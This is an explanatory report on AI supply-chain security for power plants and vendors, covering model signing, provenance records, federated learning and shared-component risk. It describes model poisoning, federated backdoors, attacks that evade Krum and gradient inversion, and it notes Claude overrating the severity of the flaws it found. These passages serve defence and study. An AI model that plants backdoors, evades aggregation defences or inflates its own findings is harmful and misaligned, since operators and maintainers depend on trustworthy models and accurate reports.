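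If a private signing key leaks, an attacker can sign malicious files with it. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a way to sign models without keeping a long-lived key. The training system proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log, where a vendor can look for unauthorized signatures made in its name. However, an attacker who controls the vendor's release system could also obtain a genuine certificate. The log entry would look like a normal release, and the vendor would notice only if it compared the log with its release schedule.

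### Recording how the vendor made the model

A provenance record describes how a supplier made a file and what went into it. The main framework for these records in software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose *Build* track has four levels.

| Level | What the supplier does | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provides a record of who built the software, by what process and from what main input | Honest mistakes, but the record is easy to forge |
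| 2 | Builds on a hosted platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Uses a hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, for example by an insider or with stolen credentials |

SLSA compares a software bill of materials (SBOM) to an ingredient label, and its own guidelines to the food-safety rules that make the label credible. A retraining run resembles a software build because it turns a base model, maintenance records and training code into new weights. The vendor could therefore record the hash of every input. If it later discovered that one plant had labelled failures as healthy, it could look up which model versions were trained on that plant's batch of records.

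CoSAI describes signed statements of this kind and others that record a property of the model, such as its test score. A vendor could sign the results of testing a retrained model on a fixed set of recorded failures. The signature would show that the vendor had made the claim, which would help in a dispute, but the power company would still have to repeat the test to know whether the claim was true.

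A SLSA level covers a product but not its dependencies. The vendor's monitoring software could reach level 3 even if its base model has no provenance record. The levels also offer little protection against a supplier that deliberately produces malicious software.

### Three attacks on a signed model

In the simplest case, an attacker breaks into the vendor's download server and changes weights in a model that the vendor has already signed. When the power company's software recomputes the hashes, the weights file no longer matches the manifest and the check fails. The attacker could write a new manifest but, even with control of the whole server, couldn't sign it as the vendor without the vendor's key.

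But if someone poisons the model before the vendor signs it, the vendor hashes and signs the poisoned weights, and every later check succeeds because nobody has changed the file since. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that comparing the two signed versions would expose an insider who altered it in between. This would not catch poison that came from the maintenance records or the base model, because the weights would already be bad when training ended.

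The remaining attack relies on a similar name. An attacker could open an account called ExampleLab-AI, upload a poisoned copy of timeseries-base and sign it under that name. The signature is genuine, so the check succeeds if the vendor's engineer takes the expected signer from the attacker's page. The check rejects the copy only if the vendor decided beforehand to accept no signature but Example Lab's, and got the lab's signing details from a source the attacker doesn't control.

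Publishers can make signatures easier to check by announcing the identity they sign with. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models which email address and identity provider to expect. After confirming such details, a vendor should save them in its own settings so that engineers don't have to look them up at every download.

### Compressed copies

A signature covers only particular files, and the model a firm runs may not be one of them. Many users run compressed language models, with each weight rounded to about four bits so the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party often makes the compressed copy, which the original publisher's signature doesn't cover. If the third party signs the copy, that proves who made it but not that it is faithful to the original.

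An outsider could check a compressed model by compressing the original again and comparing the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 that contained model files recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. The missing information included the compiler and its settings, which affect how a computer rounds numbers. The format has no field for these details.

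Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four collections that disclosed their other inputs, then reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If everyone used it, an exact comparison would be practical. But the comparison would not detect a backdoor in the original model, because compressing that model without tampering would reproduce the backdoor too.

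These results apply most directly to language models at head office, but a vendor might also compress a failure predictor to fit a small controller, and the power company would then face the same question. Fine-tuning creates a similar break because Example Lab's signature covers the download, while the vendor's covers the retrained model. Only a provenance record connects the two.

### How complete the records are

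The largest measurement so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), generated inventories for 97,940 public models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. It used an open-source tool that collects whatever each model's page discloses, writes it in CycloneDX format and scores the resulting inventory out of 100. The average score was 54, and none scored above 69.

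| Information | Share of inventories that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training or reference datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Almost every inventory had something in the description field, but only 211 of those descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A buyer who checked only that the fields were filled in would therefore greatly overestimate how much information the inventories contain. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 inventories, which suggests that the tool did not extract them properly. About 84% of the models generate text, so the figures may not hold for models that read sensor data.

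Missing lineage information is the more serious gap for a buyer trying to trace a compromised model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model in their metadata. Some of the others had no base model because they were trained from scratch, but the figures don't show how many. Only 7.1% named their training datasets. Erfan and colleagues found 39.4%, probably because they excluded rarely downloaded models.

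Both studies describe public model pages, not the records that vendors give to customers. An equipment vendor knows which model it downloaded and which plants supplied its data, so it could write a much better inventory than any tool could assemble from a web page. But the vendor still couldn't include details that the base model's publisher never disclosed.

There seems to be no recent count of how many public models are signed. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

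Signatures are useless if nobody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres load models, reports that checking them at download is still a manual step. Some automation exists, such as a tool distributed by Red Hat that can verify a model before the program using it starts.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that mandates increased the number of signatures and dedicated tools improved their quality. Maintainers who started signing also tended to continue. If a large utility required signatures in its contracts, its vendors might therefore keep signing, though the study did not cover industrial suppliers.

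### Objections to inventories

An inventory lists what the vendor shipped, but the system may change while it is in use. The generator's model stays the same between updates, so one record per update is enough, and the monitoring server can check the model's hash each time it loads the file. A language model that head office rents over the internet is harder to track because the provider can replace it at any time and the customer has no file to hash. CISA acknowledges that frequent changes make it difficult to use SBOMs for cloud software, and suggests that providers could supply snapshots automatically. Until they do, the customer depends on the provider to announce changes.

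Vendors may also object that an inventory gives away trade secrets, such as their choice of base model or data supplier. It could also help attackers by revealing which vulnerable libraries a plant uses. These concerns are reasonable grounds for restricting access to the record, but not for refusing to provide one. CISA allows suppliers to limit who sees an SBOM and to withhold entries if they mark them as withheld, although a buyer may then treat the record as incomplete. The vendor could label the other plants' data with codes, as in the sample record, without naming the plants. It should still name the base model, because the power company needs that name to search for a compromised model on its own.

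Records also go out of date. A vendor that retrains its model every week would produce 52 new records a year, which is practical only if its software writes them automatically. Keeping old records is harder, because plants update slowly and forty plants might be running ten different versions. Each owner needs the record for its installed version, possibly for as long as the equipment stays in service.

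A record may be wrong from the start, through carelessness or dishonesty. The vendor's signature on an SBOM proves who wrote it but does not prove that it is accurate. CISA suggests using software that analyses a product to find components missing from its list. This works reasonably well for libraries, but no routine scan can reliably identify which base model a set of weights came from or which plants' data the model was trained on. Generating the record during training is more promising. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool called AIBoMGen that does this by recording the datasets, model details and hashes and signing the result. This would make it harder for a vendor to forget a component, though a dishonest one could still give the tool false information.

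The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and needs to work with other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those tools help only after somebody has discovered and reported a problem, and poisoned models can go unnoticed for a long time. The tools also need staff to run them. A small utility with no security team could pay its integrator to store its SBOMs and search them whenever a new warning appears.

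## How can firms pool data and models safely?

The sample inventory lists maintenance records from forty plants because failures are rare at any one of them. If a generator fails once every five years, a plant with one generator would take 250 years to record 50 failures, while forty such plants together would take a little over six.

The gain from pooling can be large. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* used simulated engine data from NASA, split between four operators with 50 engines each. When operators trained alone, their predictions of an engine's remaining life had an average (root-mean-square) error of 17.92 flights, compared with 13.77 for a model trained on all the data.

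In return, each plant takes on new risks. Its readings can reveal how it runs, another plant's bad records can spoil the model it relies on, and the vendor may later use the data for something the plant never agreed to.

### What to keep out of the pool

CISA and its partners divide operational technology data by how long they stay sensitive. Engineering configuration data include network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and safety information. Plants seldom replace their equipment, so a stolen diagram can help an attacker for years.

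Process readings, such as temperatures, voltages and flow rates, go out of date quickly, but a long series of them can show how much a plant produces and when it stops. A model trained on the readings may retain some of that information even after the plant has deleted the originals.

A failure model needs vibration readings and repair dates but not a network diagram, so the power company can leave the diagram out. Sensitive details are harder to separate from maintenance records, because a technician's note may name a controller, its software version and a safety device that somebody bypassed during the repair. The company should remove such details before it sends the records.

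The agencies also advise owners to find out where a vendor stores their data and who can change the data, and to agree on a data usage policy that covers location, encryption and storage. The policy should also cover the trained model. If the power company leaves the pool, the vendor can quickly delete its readings, but removing their influence from the model generally means retraining it without those readings.

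### Federated learning

Federated learning lets plants train a shared model without handing over their records. For the generator, it would work like this:

1. The vendor's server sends the current model to every plant.
2. Each plant trains the model briefly on its own records.
3. Each plant sends back an update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.
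5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats. The aircraft-engine researchers ran 50 rounds.

The usual average gives more weight to plants with more data. If plant $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and sends the update $\delta_k$, the model's weights change from $w_t$ to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\,\delta_k$$

A dishonest plant could therefore gain influence by exaggerating $n_k$, unless the server limits or checks the number.

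Federated learning works best when the participants' equipment fails in similar ways. When all four aircraft operators had engines with the same type of fault, the shared model's error was 14.16, close to the 14.02 of a model trained on the combined data. In the mixed group from the start of this section, half the operators also had engines with a second type of fault. Across five runs, averaging the models in this group achieved only about a third of the possible improvement, and one run showed no improvement.

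The researchers got better results when each operator kept its own final layers of the network and shared the rest. The error fell to 15.02, but they scored each operator only on its own type of engine, which is an easier test. A pool of different generator models would probably need a similar split.

### One false update among ten

Suppose ten plants with equal amounts of data each send an update for a single weight. Nine are honest and send 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24. The table shows how the tenth plant's update affects the mean and the median, which here is the midpoint of the two middle values.

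| What the tenth plant sends | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, an ordinary honest update | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −3.80, a crude sabotage attempt | −0.20 | 0.195 |
| 0.15, a small false shift | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 0.90, an honest update from the only plant to have seen a rare fault | 0.27 | 0.205 |

If firms combine their model updates by taking the mean, one saboteur can reverse the direction in which the model learns. The median barely moves, because it depends on the order of the values, not on how extreme they are.

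A small false shift is harder to deal with because it looks like an honest update, and an attacker can repeat it every round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that optimise false updates to get past common defences.

In the last row, the median gives almost no weight to the plant with the rare fault. This problem matters especially in industry, because learning about rare faults is the reason for the pool. A server cannot determine from the number alone whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from a plant with useful new data.

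### How well robust averaging works

The aircraft-engine researchers tested the backdoor described earlier, in which one low temperature reading makes a failing engine look healthy. They also tested crude sabotage by two of the four operators, who reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten. The server either took the mean or median of the updates or used Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

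| Method | Error with no attacker | Backdoor success, one attacker | Error with two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.59 | 94.9% | 84.03 |
| Median | 16.72 | 49.8% | 84.03 |
| Krum | 18.65 | 6.4% | 23.97 |

Krum was by far the best defence, but even with no attacker, its error was higher than the 17.92 that operators averaged by training alone, so these operators would have lost the entire benefit of pooling. Combining Krum with private final layers cut the backdoor's success to 2.8%, with an error of 17.63 on the easier test. Private layers without Krum were unreliable. The backdoor still worked 63% of the time on average against the honest operators, because it was in the part of the network that they shared.

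A larger pool weakens the backdoor. With six operators instead of four, its success rate fell to 45.8% under the mean, 11.6% under the median and 3.4% under Krum. Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers requires at least $2f + 3$ participants, so four operators are too few for it to cover even one attacker. A pool of forty plants could in theory tolerate 18 attackers.

These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker did not adapt to them. The researchers cite work in which an attacker poisoned only a few critical layers, evaded a version of Krum and succeeded up to 97% of the time. They recommend testing the shared model on inputs that contain possible triggers, which is good advice, although a plant can test only the triggers its staff think of.

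### What an update can reveal

Records kept on site can still leak through model updates, because each update depends on the data that produced it. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct time series from federated updates, using three electricity datasets and one air-quality dataset. They assumed a server that follows the rules but tries to learn its participants' data.

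In the basic attack, the server invents readings, calculates the update they would have produced, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the readings until the two updates match.

If a participant computes its update from a single example, part of the answer follows from algebra. Suppose the network's last layer turns an input $x$ into a forecast $Wx + b$ of $N$ values, and training minimises the mean squared error against the true values $y$. The gradients, which determine the update, are

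$$g_b = \frac{2}{N}(Wx + b - y), \qquad G_W = g_b\,x^{T}$$

The server has both gradients, so it can find $x$ by dividing any row of $G_W$ by the matching entry of $g_b$, if that entry is not zero. It can then calculate $y = Wx + b - \frac{N}{2}g_b$. In the electricity tests, $y$ was a full day of consumption.

Meijer and colleagues measured the error on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy and 2 is the worst possible. For a simple, fully connected network and one example per update, the error was below 0.0001 on all four datasets. A more complex network made the earlier readings that the model forecasts from harder to recover. On one electricity dataset, the error for those readings was 0.081 with one example per update and 0.554 with four.

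Plants can therefore protect themselves considerably by training on many examples before they send an update. The aircraft operators went through all their data twice in each round, which would probably make this attack much harder. But a power company that joins a pool should ask how much training each member does between updates, since "the data never leave the site" is true even if they do very little.

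### Hiding updates from the server

With secure aggregation, the server learns the total of the updates but not the individual ones. For example, two plants can agree on a secret random number. One plant adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. Each update then looks like noise, but the numbers cancel in the total.

This conflicts with the defences against poisoning. In the ten-plant example, the server would see only a total of −2.00, so it could not calculate the median or identify the plant that sent −3.80.

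*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem. The server recovers after an attack and uses reputation scores to choose who takes part in later rounds, without sorting or inspecting individual updates. In a test with 12 participants, the attacker's score stayed around 0.05, while honest participants scored at least 0.85. However, one of the attacks was random noise, which is much easier to notice than a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

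### The price of privacy noise

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about its training data. A number called the privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, sets the limit. In the simplest version, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. That factor is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 10.

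The server can add the noise when it combines the updates, but then the plants have to trust the server. Alternatively, each plant can add noise before sending anything, which requires less trust but much more noise in total.

*Private Computation Space* (2026), a study of federated learning in agriculture, compared adding noise at the server with adding it at each site. On one task, the shared model scored 0.85 out of 1 without noise, while the best site's own model scored 0.71. Noise at the server reduced the shared model's score to 0.71 even with a privacy budget of 10 or more, so the best site gained nothing by taking part. Noise at each site reduced it to 0.55 with a budget of 100, below the 0.58 that the worst site's own model scored.

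A second task, which used data from ten stations in different climate zones, went better. Adding noise at the server, with a budget of about 10.5, reduced the share of variation the model explained from 0.88 to 0.84.

Budgets this large give a weak formal guarantee, though real attacks usually extract far less than the guarantee allows. The guarantee may also cover only a single record, such as one vibration reading, when a plant wants to hide months of production patterns. Protecting a plant's whole contribution takes more noise. *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces*, a 2025 survey, adds that giving every participant the same budget often reduces accuracy too much, especially when their data differ greatly. A buyer offered a "differentially private" model should ask what $\varepsilon$ is and what counts as one record.

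### Industrial data spaces

Firms that need to exchange the records themselves can use a data space, a network in which each participant keeps its data on its own systems and offers it to others on stated terms. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval and Natural Language Driven Data* (2026) describes the design published by the International Data Spaces Association, in which each firm runs a connector, a program that finds other participants' data, negotiates terms and transfers the data. A clearing house logs the negotiations and transfers. According to *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026), trust in these networks depends on certified connectors, decentralised identity management and policies on how recipients may use data.

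Catena-X is a data space for the car industry. Under Catena-X's *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0*, an offer consists of a dataset, an access policy and a usage policy. The access policy determines who can see the offer. The usage policy becomes the terms of a legally binding contract when another firm accepts the offer.

The provider must always check that the other firm is a member, even if the access policy doesn't mention it. The connector does this with a digital credential, a signed statement that software can verify. Most other terms depend on the recipient choosing to follow them.

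| Term | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The recipient belongs to Catena-X | The connector checks a credential |
| The recipient is a particular company | The connector checks a credential, if the provider asks for this |
| The recipient has accepted the shared rules on data exchange | The connector checks a credential |
| The recipient will use the data only for a stated purpose | The recipient agrees, and contract law applies |
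| Time limits, confidentiality, liability and what happens to the data afterwards | The terms are machine-readable, but contract law applies |
| Special terms between two firms | A separate contract, which the offer can cite by number |

*Policies in Catena-X*, documentation from Eclipse Tractus-X, the open-source project behind the Catena-X software, confirms that connectors do not check purposes against credentials. One standard purpose lets a recipient analyse quality problems and notify affected customers or suppliers. If the recipient also used the data to train a model for sale, the connector would not detect it. The provider could sue for breach of contract only if it found out.

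*MY DATA Control Technologies*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes stronger technical controls, such as rules that limit a connector to processing data five times a day, restrict access to working hours or mask personal details. Fraunhofer relies on connectors that can prove which software they are running, so that a provider can trust the recipient's connector to apply the rules. But if the recipient is allowed to move the data to a separate training server, the connector can no longer count how often anyone uses it. A contract that allows use "until 31 December" should also specify whether a model trained before that date must be deleted.

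Identity checks can make federated learning safer too. Combining participants' updates by their median fails when attackers control half the participants, and without identity checks one attacker could register as twenty plants. A credential tied to a real company makes that much harder, though it doesn't show that the company's records are correct.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with five other agencies from four countries in all, lists ten practices for protecting the data behind AI systems. They range from tracking where data came from to deleting them securely. Applied to the vendor's pool of maintenance records, the central ones would work as follows:

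1. Each plant signs every batch of records it sends.
2. The vendor checks the batch for errors and signs of tampering before storing it.
3. The vendor keeps the records in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. Anyone who corrects a record signs the new version.
4. Before each training run, the vendor's software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and the vendor audits the data.

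If each plant signed its records, the signatures would expose tampering by an intruder after the records reached the vendor, and they would show which plant had sent a bad batch. They would not stop a plant from signing records that wrongly label failures as healthy.

NSA and its partners also urge firms to consider requiring anyone who supplies data or models to certify that what they supply is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoning could honestly sign this, so the power company should also ask what checks the supplier ran. The agencies suggest that suppliers provide test results as evidence.

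The agencies' advice to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples needs updating. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues show that this can fail, or even strengthen a backdoor.

The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance usually indicate drift, meaning that conditions have moved away from the training data, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. But an abrupt change can also have an innocent cause, such as a plant engineer replacing a sensor with one that reports in different units, and a backdoor may cause no visible change. Staff can use the rule to decide what to investigate first, but not to determine the cause.

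For federated learning, the agencies recommend secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result without revealing each party's input. This protects the plants' secrets, but the recommendation doesn't cover how to detect a false update when nobody can see the inputs. The agencies also say that AI output should generally have the same classification as the input data, which complicates any pooling arrangement. If forty plants supply confidential readings, the vendor may have to treat the forecasts as confidential too, including when delivering them to a plant's competitors.

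### ETSI and the data supply chain

In a 2021 report on data supply-chain security, ETSI surveyed how developers obtain training data and looked for gaps in the standards that keep such data traceable and intact. ETSI's later AI security standard leaves one of these gaps open for industrial pools, since it recommends but does not require naming the sources of private records.

Federated learning makes documentation harder because the vendor never sees the records. It also changes who is responsible, since every plant that trains the shared model locally could count as a Developer under ETSI's standard. A power company that joined to avoid handing over its data might then have to document and test a model it only partly controls.

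The pool's agreement should settle this before training starts. It could make the vendor responsible for testing and documenting the shared model, and require each plant to keep a signed log of the records it used in each training round. If the model later missed a type of bearing wear, the vendor could ask the plants to check their logs for mislabelled failures, and no plant would have to hand over its readings.

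## What if many firms depend on the same component?

When forty plants run the same model, its mistakes affect all of them. People can see this risk only by looking at the whole industry, or at a grid that needs most of its generators on any given day.

### The same average, with much worse bad years

A hypothetical industry has 100 firms, each with a 2% chance of being compromised in any year. If the firms use unrelated components, a compromise at one doesn't affect the chances of the others. If all 100 run the same component, with the same 2% chance of being compromised, a compromise reaches every firm at once.

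| | Unrelated components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims a year | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 14 |
| Chance of a year with no victims | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of 10 or more victims in a year | About 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 |

If an incident hits 10 or more firms in the industry with the shared component, it hits 100. This industry also has far more years without an incident than the other one. It has a 55% chance of going 30 years without an incident, so a clean record is weak evidence that the component is safe.

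The average number of victims is the same, so the shared component is worse only if 100 compromises in one year do more harm than 100 spread over 50 years. In industry they often would. A grid keeps spare capacity for the loss of one large generator, and a region has only so many repair crews and spare bearings. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of victims, $n$. Average harm is then

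$$E[n^2] = \mathrm{Var}(n) + (E[n])^2$$

For unrelated components, this comes to 1.96 + 4 = 5.96. For the shared component, it is 0.02 × 100² = 200. To match the unrelated components, the shared one would need a yearly chance of compromise of about 0.06% instead of 2%, which makes it about 34 times less likely to be compromised than each of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of victims. If harm rises in proportion to the number of victims, the shared component breaks even at 2%. If harm grows with the power 1.5, the component must be about six times safer. The calculation also assumes that a compromise reaches every user, although some plants will be running an older version or will have a network that blocks the attack. It also treats firms with unrelated components as fully independent, but the attacks on American water systems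 in July 2026 hit many utilities in one month without any shared component.

### When dependence is only partial

Most industries fall between these extremes, with a few suppliers of different sizes. If supplier $i$ serves a share $s_i$ of the $N$ firms, and each supplier independently has a chance $p$ of a compromise, average harm is

$$E[n^2] = N^2\left[p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2 + p^2\right]$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The table applies the formula to the same 100 firms.

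| Suppliers | Average harm | Chance that half or more of the firms are victims in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2% |
| 2 of equal size | 102 | 4% |
| 4 of equal size | 53 | 0.2% |
| 10 of equal size | 24 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 100 (one per firm) | 6 | Practically zero |

Having two equal suppliers instead of one doubles the chance of losing half the industry, because a compromise at either is enough, but it cuts the chance of losing the whole industry from 2% to 0.04%. Adding suppliers helps less when one dominates. With one supplier at 70% of the market and three at 10% each, average harm is 106, slightly worse than with two equal suppliers.

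Firms also have risks that don't come from the shared component. Even if that component accounts for only a tenth of each firm's 2% risk, average harm is about 25, four times the figure for unrelated components.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

The table assumes that suppliers fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

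Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, which supports the idea that shared components cause shared errors. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer who picks the two best products may therefore get less diversity than one who picks a good product and a mediocre one.

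Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since good models should all give a low rank to an applicant who is a poor match.

A simple formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent models. If each pair among $N$ models has an error correlation of $\rho$, then

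$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model forecasting events, which made ten copies equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. Mixing models helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research on 12 code-writing models in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

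These figures are hard to carry over to a plant. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and which models and questions they include. For example, two models may pick the same wrong answer just because it looks the most plausible. All these studies also concern language models, not models that read vibration sensors. Still, failure records are scarce, and if two vendors train their models on the same few public datasets, both models could easily miss the same kind of bearing wear.

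### Faulty updates without an attacker

The best-known failure of a shared component began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to its software on customers' Windows computers. It was not an attack, and no AI model was involved. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, which made the program read beyond its allotted memory and crash the computer.

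Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage took down 8.5 million devices, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). Hospitals cancelled surgery, airlines grounded planes, and emergency call centres had outages lasting hours, according to Communications of the ACM. Staff had to repair every machine by hand, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* reports that recovery was still under way four days later. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July.

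Some of those who lost service may never have heard of CrowdStrike. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the systems that failed included one used by more than half of Britain's GP surgeries.

The update closely resembles a retrained model because it changed how the software behaved without changing the program itself. The Pragmatic Engineer recommends, among its lessons, treating configuration like code, with the same testing and gradual release. The same should apply to model weights, which a vendor could otherwise send out under looser rules than it applies to its software.

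A larger service, Microsoft's Exchange Online email, failed in November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect that caused no trouble until planned maintenance had reduced capacity, other traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that the defect arrived in a July update and that the failure eventually disabled more than 80% of the affected gateway servers. Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes for nearly a day. More than 90 countries and territories each logged at least 1,000 outage reports, according to Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

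The year's other big cloud outages also came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not attacks (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). A rule on shared risk that covers only attacks would therefore miss most of the recent cases. For industrial AI, there appears to be no public count of how many plants run any particular failure-prediction model, or how many products are built on the same base model.

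### Why each firm spends too little

Suppose an independent laboratory could test every new version of the generator's model for €200,000 a year, and the tests would save each of the 40 plants an average of €20,000 a year in breakdowns. No plant would pay the whole bill itself. Together, the plants would save €800,000 a year, and splitting the bill would cost each of them €5,000. But each plant would be even better off if the other 39 paid, since the vendor would fix the model for everyone.

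Part of the loss also falls on people outside the industry. When several generators trip in the same week, factories stop and hospitals switch to diesel backup, and the power company pays for little of these losses. A company that weighs only its own losses will buy less protection than the public would want.

Buyers also have trouble judging quality. If one vendor checks its training records carefully and another does not, their products may still perform equally well in a demonstration. The buyer then has little reason to pay more for the careful vendor's product, so that vendor has little reason to stay careful. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car.

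If every buyer demands the same minimum requirements, a careless vendor can't undercut a careful one by skipping them. A common baseline also makes it easier to share the work of testing. ETSI requires each operator to re-run evaluations, but forty operators who run the same test on the same model learn hardly more than one would. They could instead agree to each test for a different type of fault and share the results.

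The baseline has to be demanding enough that some vendors don't already meet it. Otherwise it adds paperwork and gives buyers false confidence. Vendors may also prepare only for a uniform test, so the group should change some of the recorded failures every year.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Publicly announcing a flaw in a shared component alerts attackers at the same time as users. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds the flaw first tells the maintainer privately. The maintainer then prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period.

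This order works better for offices than for plants. A power company that plans its updates weeks ahead may still be running the flawed version when the details come out. The agreed period should allow for this delay, or the maintainer should tell operators of critical equipment in advance. A poisoned model is even harder to handle because the maintainer may have no quick fix, but an early private warning would still let the plants switch to their vibration alarms.

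AI is now straining this process. Since April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), a model proposes candidate flaws in open-source projects. Some candidates go to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other reports directly, without that check, and these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by early November. It also publishes a hash of each finding before it can reveal the details, so that anyone can later confirm what it had recorded.

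| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had released about one patch for every eight reports, partly because many reports were recent. But the backlog is growing. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches from the same dashboard. Over the next two months, the models added nearly 12,000 candidates, while maintainers released about 200 patches. Human review is also a bottleneck, since the security firms had examined only a sixth of the candidates.

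*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from Garrity's employer, the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger and 15 new ones in two months. The ledger doesn't name the project a flaw affects until the disclosure period ends, which may partly explain why the count is lower than 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's data and concluded that some of it holds, while some rests on a reading the data do not support.

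The raw number of flaws overstates the danger. Garrity reports that among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Even so, maintainers have to read a report to learn that it is minor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities.

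Some of the flaws are in software components that plants use. The public entries include a high-severity flaw in open62541, a library for OPC UA, which is a common standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. A critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library popular in small devices, let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to identify one another. An equipment vendor could use either library without its customers knowing.

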